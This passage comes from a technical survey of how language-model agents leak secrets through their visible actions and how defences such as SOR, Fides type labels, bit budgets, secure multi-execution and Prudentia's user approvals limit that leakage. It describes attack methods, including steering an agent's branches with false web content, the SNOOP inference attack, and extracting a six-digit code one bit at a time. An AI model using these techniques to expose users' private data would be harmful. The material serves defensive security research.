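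Chow and colleagues sort web tasks into three classes. The shares below come from an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.

| Class | What the task needs | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | ordinary code can process all the data | add the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a cart | 81% |
| Safe with Influence | a model may have to interpret text, but the possible operations are known | summarise product reviews | 19% |
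| Replan-Needed | the data determine which operations are needed | do whatever the incoming emails ask | 0% |

A "Safe" task isn't necessarily data-independent, because its program may contain branches and loops. It is also vulnerable to false data. A seller who faked a rating could get the wrong headphones into the cart even if no model read any text.

Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that had the same site information but chose its actions one at a time. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the other agent, and cost about twice as much. None of the WASP attacks against Baya succeeded. But Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that change a task's outcome through permitted branches, so this result doesn't show whether Baya resists branch steering. They also assume that website operators are trustworthy,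 which rules out the observer in the medical example.

Baya may rewrite a failed program up to three times. It returns only restricted error messages to keep planted text away from the planner. But a secret that makes a program fail can still affect what the agent does next, as in CaMeL's retry loop. A task can succeed on any of four attempts or fail on all of them, so an observer who could count the failures could learn up to log2 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

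### When steering exposes a secret

Branch steering is a failure of integrity. An attacker who uses a false price to make an agent buy something has caused harm without learning anything confidential. Steering also exposes a secret if it leads to an action that depends on the secret and that the attacker can see. Here is a plan that allows both kinds of harm:

```
1  letter    := read_letter()
2  condition := ask_quarantined("Which condition does this name?", letter)
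3  page      := open_front_page()
4  leaflets  := ask_quarantined("Does this site offer leaflets?", page)
5  if leaflets = "no" then subscribe_to_newsletter()
6  if leaflets = "yes" and condition = "A" then download_leaflet()
```

If the site falsely claims to have no leaflets, the assistant subscribes the user to a newsletter. This may be a nuisance, but it happens for all four conditions, so the operator learns nothing about the letter. If the site claims to have leaflets, the assistant requests one only for A. The plan isn't robust, because the operator can change the page to find out whether the letter is A.

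The operator can use only the tests that the plan contains. This plan has one test of the letter, so running the plan again on the same letter would reveal nothing more. If the plan had a separate test for each condition, and each test depended on a different claim about the site, the operator could change the claims between runs and identify the condition in at most three runs.

Steering can also reveal an existing leak to someone new. Suppose the assistant opens a clinic's booking site only for C and D, and a misleading advertisement on that site sends it to an advertiser's site. The clinic would have seen the visit anyway, but now the advertiser can also infer that the letter names C or D. Myers and colleagues rule out the equivalent in ordinary programs by not allowing attacker code at any point where whether it runs depends on a secret, because the attacker would learn about the secret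 from the code running, even if the program declassified nothing.

COBRA could block the visit to the advertiser if the plan didn't permit that site. It wouldn't necessarily stop the leaflet download, since the health site is a permitted destination and COBRA's limits don't track which decisions depended on a secret. A secrecy check on the pc label, like SPA's, would reject line 6 whatever the site claimed, but would allow the newsletter subscription. The agent would need a rule against making that call based on untrusted data to block the subscription.

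## What can be done when actions must depend on secrets?

A user who receives the medical letter may want the assistant to find a page about the condition named in the letter. A strict secrecy check blocks this, because the assistant's choice of page would depend on the letter. Instead of blocking it, developers can hide the choice among decoys, limit how much the choice reveals, base the public requests on a fake letter, or ask the user for permission.

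### Fetching every page

The simplest way to hide a choice is to take every option. The assistant downloads all four pages of the health website in a fixed order, then reads the one it needs on the user's computer. The site's operator sees the same four requests for every letter, so the leakage falls from 2 bits to 0. The assistant must also do this for condition A, because skipping the site for A would still leak 0.81 bits on average.

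Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), which Liang and colleagues designed as a countermeasure to their own SNOOP attack, applies this idea to ordinary browsing. It has three stages:

1. When the agent opens a web page, SOR fetches the resources that the page links to and stores copies of them. It has a fixed budget for this, which doesn't depend on the user's question, the agent's memory or the current subtask.
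2. The agent follows links as usual, but they now lead to the stored copies, so its choice produces no outside request.
3. If the agent needs something that SOR hasn't stored, SOR requests it in a batch with other resources picked at random, in a shuffled order. It stores all the results.

SOR works inside the software that fetches pages, and it does not change the agent's reasoning. Liang and colleagues tested it with all 12 combinations of agent and model.

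| Measure | Without SOR | With SOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange questions: precision | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| StackExchange questions: recall | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| StackExchange questions: F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| User profiles: precision | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| User profiles: recall | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| User profiles: F1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Pages fetched per StackExchange question | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Model tokens per StackExchange question | 23,800 | 31,300 |
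| Model time per StackExchange question | 224 s | 285 s |

For questions in the dialogues, F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.30. The overhead was similar, with 4.5 times as many page fetches, 1.1 times as many tokens and 1.3 times as much model time. Much of the extra load therefore falls on the websites, which have to serve pages that nobody reads. Liang and colleagues give no figures for the quality of the agents' answers under SOR.

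### Why the attacker still scores 0.39

Part of the remaining score comes from the way F1 works. Suppose the operator of the health website sees requests for all four pages and guesses that the patient has all four conditions. The right condition is on the list, so recall is 1. One guess in four is right, so precision is 0.25, and

> F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

The operator has learned nothing and still scores 0.4. The SOR results have the same pattern, with high recall and precision between a quarter and a third.

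However, the attacker probably learned something. SNOOP narrows down a question in stages, and its paths were about four levels deep. If every page offered four options, fetching every branch to that depth would take 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 requests. The agents made about 28, yet covered 91% of the right concepts. Requests unrelated to the question would have missed most of those concepts, so some requests must have depended on the question, which the third stage of SOR allows.

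The third stage also gets weaker if the agent requests the same thing again. Suppose the assistant requests the page it needs together with one random decoy from the other three. The operator can narrow the condition down to two candidates, so 1 bit leaks. If the assistant later clears its stored copies and repeats the request with a new random decoy, the two batches will usually share only the page it needs. They share both pages a third of the time, so the average leakage after two batches is 2 − 1/3 = 1.67 bits. Using the same decoy each time would keep the leakage at 1 bit.

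Liang and colleagues ran the same attack with and without SOR. An attacker who knew about SOR could look for pages that keep turning up in different batches, or put more links on a page than the fixed budget covers. The agent would then need the third stage more often.

### Actions that can't have decoys

Decoys work for reading because a page request usually has little effect beyond an entry in a log, and the assistant can discard pages it doesn't need. A payment or an email has effects that the assistant can't discard. If four clinics each treat one of the conditions, the assistant could hide the diagnosis from the user's bank by paying all four, but the user would then need three refunds. Booking four appointments and cancelling three would waste the clinics' time, and the cancellations would show which booking was real.

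Some web links cause the same problem. Following one may unsubscribe the user from a service or confirm an order, and software that fetches every link would trigger these actions. SOR therefore needs a reliable way to tell which links only return a page.

An assistant can sometimes avoid decoys by finding one action that suits every case. For example, it could send the user's family doctor the same email asking for a call, whatever the condition. This works only if the assistant sends the email for all four letters and the doctor can handle the next steps in each case.

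### Limiting each answer to a few bits

If the visible action has to vary, the developer can limit how much it varies. In Fides, the planning model can restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers. For example, the planner might send the question "Does this letter recommend further reading?" and allow only true or false. Fides enforces this through constrained decoding, which prevents the quarantined model from producing text in any other form.

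Costa and colleagues add the form of the answer to its label. They order the types by how much information a value can carry:

> Boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string

A Boolean has two possible values, an enumeration has a fixed list, and a string can be any text. Each label then pairs a secrecy level with a type, as in (secret, Boolean), and the join works on each part separately. An administrator can then write a policy that allows a secret Boolean to influence a public call but blocks a secret string.

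In Costa and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner queries the quarantined model and reads its one-bit answer on whether there is a request. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. The planner could also have the quarantined model select from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. The researchers left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it, so their results don't show how well this works.

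In the medical letter example, a Boolean answer lets the assistant decide whether to open the front page, and that decision reveals at most one bit. An answer that names one of the four conditions would let the assistant open the right page, but that answer contains the whole secret. The user therefore has to choose between getting a useful page and keeping the diagnosis private. The type label makes this choice explicit but doesn't remove it.

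### Keeping a running budget

The type label describes one answer at a time. Two Boolean answers have four possible combinations, but the join of two Boolean labels is still Boolean, however many answers the planner reads. Twenty yes-or-no answers have

> 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible combinations. That is enough to identify any six-digit security code. The planner could ask whether the code is above 499,999, then keep halving the range. If a public action follows from each answer, an observer can reconstruct the code, even though every answer passed a check that allows only Booleans.

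To prevent this, the system has to keep a running total for each secret. If the planner reads *n* answers with k₁, k₂, …, kₙ options, it may continue only while

> log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ ≤ B

where B is the budget in bits. The answers can then have at most 2^B combinations. If these answers are the only way in which the secret can affect the agent's visible actions, an observer can distinguish at most 2^B cases. It follows that an observer's chance of guessing the secret grows by a factor of at most 2^B.

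| Secret | Chance of a right guess beforehand | With a 1-bit budget | With a 20-bit budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, four options | 1 in 4 | at most 1 in 2 | could be certain |
| Six-digit code | 1 in 1,000,000 | at most 1 in 500,000 | could be certain |
| 128-bit key | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | at most 1 in 2¹²⁷ | at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁸ |

A budget therefore protects keys better than it protects diagnoses. It also treats all bits alike, even though for some patients the whole secret is a single bit, such as whether they are pregnant.

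The system should count an answer toward the total information leaked when the planner reads it, even if no visible call follows. Otherwise an assistant that visits the site only when the answer is yes could reveal a "no" by not visiting, without the system counting it. The total also has to carry over between runs and between agents that can read the same letter. If it reset each time, an attacker could collect a long secret over many runs.

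Fides as published doesn't keep such a total, but adding one shouldn't be difficult. Costa and colleagues point out that the agent loop could record the labeled conversation and all calls so far, and policies could then refer to that record.

### Running the agent once for each level

A different approach is to let the agent act freely but keep the secret away from the copy of it that acts in public. Devriese and Piessens introduced this method for ordinary programs in 2010, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*. The system runs the whole program once for each security level, under three rules:

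- A run may send output only to destinations at its own level.
- If a run asks for data above its level, it gets a default value instead.
- If a run asks for data from a lower level, it reuses what the run at that level received, and waits for it if necessary.

Their example is a script in a webmail page that sends the text of the user's email to an outside site, along with a mark showing whether the text contains "abc". In the public run, the script gets the JavaScript value `undefined` in place of the email. It still contacts the site, but sends nothing about what the user wrote. The secret run has the real text but can't contact the site.

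Devriese and Piessens prove for a small deterministic language that secure multi-execution guarantees noninterference, even against an observer who can measure time or notice that a program never finishes. Programs that were already secure keep the same inputs and outputs on every channel, as long as they finish. Multi-execution can give both guarantees, unlike a monitor that can only stop a program, because it changes what an insecure program does.

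For the medical assistant, the public run would receive a fake letter, while the secret run would read the real one and write the private note. If the fake letter always names A, the assistant uses the health website as it would for A, whichever condition the patient has, so the leakage is 0 bits.

A problem arises when the real letter names C and the secret run requests page 3. A page request adds a line to the site's log and also returns a result. Devriese and Piessens treat such a call as an input, which the public run makes once and the secret run reuses. They assume that each such call in the secret run has an identical counterpart in the public run, which is true of a program that was already secure. This assistant was not secure, and its public run never requested page 3, so the secret run will either get the wrong page or wait forever, depending on how the system matches up the calls.

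The developer can fix this by having the assistant download all four pages whatever the letter says, so that the secret run finds page 3 among the results. Multi-execution then also protects against mistakes. If something in the real letter makes the assistant depart from the routine, it does so only in the secret run, and the operator doesn't see it.

### What a language model would need

Keeping an agent secure in this way would be easier than keeping it useful. The public run's conversation never contains the letter, so its requests can't depend on it, even if the model behaves randomly, makes mistakes or is under an attacker's control. This holds only if the two runs share no memory or files that the secret run can change, and the fake data replaces everything secret, including any diagnosis in the user's request.

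The agent is useful only if the two runs make the same public calls whenever the letter doesn't matter. Ordinary deterministic programs do this reliably. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld suggest treating randomness as another input with its own label and passing the same random values to each run. That would help as long as the two conversations are identical. Once they contain different letters, the model may word the same search differently in each run, and the secret run will look for a result that the public run never fetched. A system could allow for small differences between calls, but it would then have to decide which results are close enough.

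The fake letter also has to be believable. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld warn that a badly chosen default value can crash a program. A model that gets a blank letter might search the inbox for the real one or ask the user what went wrong. A realistic letter about A avoids this but makes the public run act as if the patient had A. This is harmless if the run only reads web pages. If it can book appointments, it may book one for the wrong condition, and the user and the assistant's private run may not notice. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld list such unnoticed changes among the method's main drawbacks.

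They also propose several extensions that would matter for agents:

- **Separate labels for the existence and the content of a message.** The arrival of a hospital letter may itself be secret. In that case the public run needs an inbox that looks the same whether or not a letter has come. Devriese and Piessens assume that an input is always there.
- **Deliberate release.** The secret run can pass a value to the public run at a point that doesn't depend on the secret. The assistant could release a one-bit answer this way and charge it to the letter's budget.
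- **Detection of leaks.** The system compares the public output that each run tries to produce. In a deterministic program, a difference means that the secret influenced the output. With a language model, many differences would be accidents of wording.

Timing can also leak secrets, so the public run should never wait for the secret run. The simplest way to ensure this is to finish the public run first. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that this order fails in programs that respond to a series of events, because a later public step can start only after an earlier secret step has ended. An assistant has the same problem if its user reads the answer about the letter before asking about the weather. The longer the private answer takes, the later the weather site gets its request.

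With two levels, the agent does roughly twice the work. Labels that list the people allowed to read each item could create many more levels. Devriese and Piessens found the overhead acceptable in a web browser, where some programs ran faster because the runs could wait for different inputs at the same time. Whether this would hold for an agent depends on how much time it spends waiting for tools and how much the extra model calls cost.

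### Asking the user

The remaining option is to let a person decide. Kolluri and colleagues studied how often an agent has to ask a person, using Prudentia, an agent they built on Fides. Prudentia's planner has access to the policy for each tool and the label of its own context, so it can look for a plan that follows the policies. Before it reads hidden data, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

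Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which marks it as trusted. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten separate calls, whereas endorsing the email requires answering only one question.

The table shows the average number of approvals each agent needed across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. The basic agent asks for approval of every consequential call, while the other three ask only when a call breaks a policy.

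| Model | Basic | Basic with labels | Fides | Prudentia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 80.0% of the tasks, and 72.7% without asking. Fides completed 78.9%, and 57.1% without asking. GPT-4o is the exception. With that model, Prudentia asked three times as often as Fides, although it also completed slightly more tasks.

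No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that broke a policy and assumed that a user would have approved them. They ran the AgentDojo tasks without attacks and left out failed tasks, in which the agents often kept trying forbidden calls. The numbers therefore measure how often a successful agent would interrupt its user, but not whether the user would answer well.

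Users can endorse untrusted data in Prudentia, but they can't declassify secret data in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether it's appropriate to release private information often depends on the situation, and they think asking the user to approve a single call captures that better. If the user declassified the medical letter so that the assistant could open the matching health page, the assistant could also mention the diagnosis in an email to the user's employer, which approving only the page request wouldn't allow.

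### Can a person see the leak?

Prudentia uses the same policies as Fides, so it wouldn't ask a person before a call without arguments, such as `open_front_page()`. To involve a person in these cases, the system would have to ask whenever the agent had read a secret and was about to do something visible, so it would ask more questions than the table indicates.

Even then, a request to approve `open_page(3)` looks harmless. To see the problem, the user has to know three things that don't appear in the call: the letter influenced the choice, other letters would have led to other pages, and the site's operator can see which page the assistant opens. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work, but suggest showing the labels and where the data came from. The user would then know that a secret was involved. To show what opening the page would reveal, the prompt would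 also need to include what the assistant would have done with a different letter. A second run with a fake letter could provide one such comparison.

Users also see the calls one at a time. Each of the 20 questions about the security code reveals only one bit, so a reasonable person might approve all of them. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who get frequent prompts start approving them without thinking. Showing users the total number of bits revealed so far about each secret would help them notice the cumulative leak, but it wouldn't reduce confirmation fatigue.

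Asking a person to approve calls doesn't prevent the leak when the assistant skips the site for A, because there is no call to approve or refuse.

The user's answer can leak information too. Suppose a patient would let the assistant visit the site for B or C but would refuse for D, which is embarrassing. The operator then sees a visit for B and C and none for A and D. If the operator knows how this patient decides, the average leakage rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. When the letter is about D, the refusal leads the operator to estimate the probability of D as 1/2, rather than the 1/3 it would have been if the patient had approved the visit.

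The patient could avoid this by deciding before anyone opens the letter, because the decision then can't depend on the letter's contents. But an advance decision has to cover all four conditions, so it can't account for the circumstances that led Kolluri and colleagues to prefer asking about each call.
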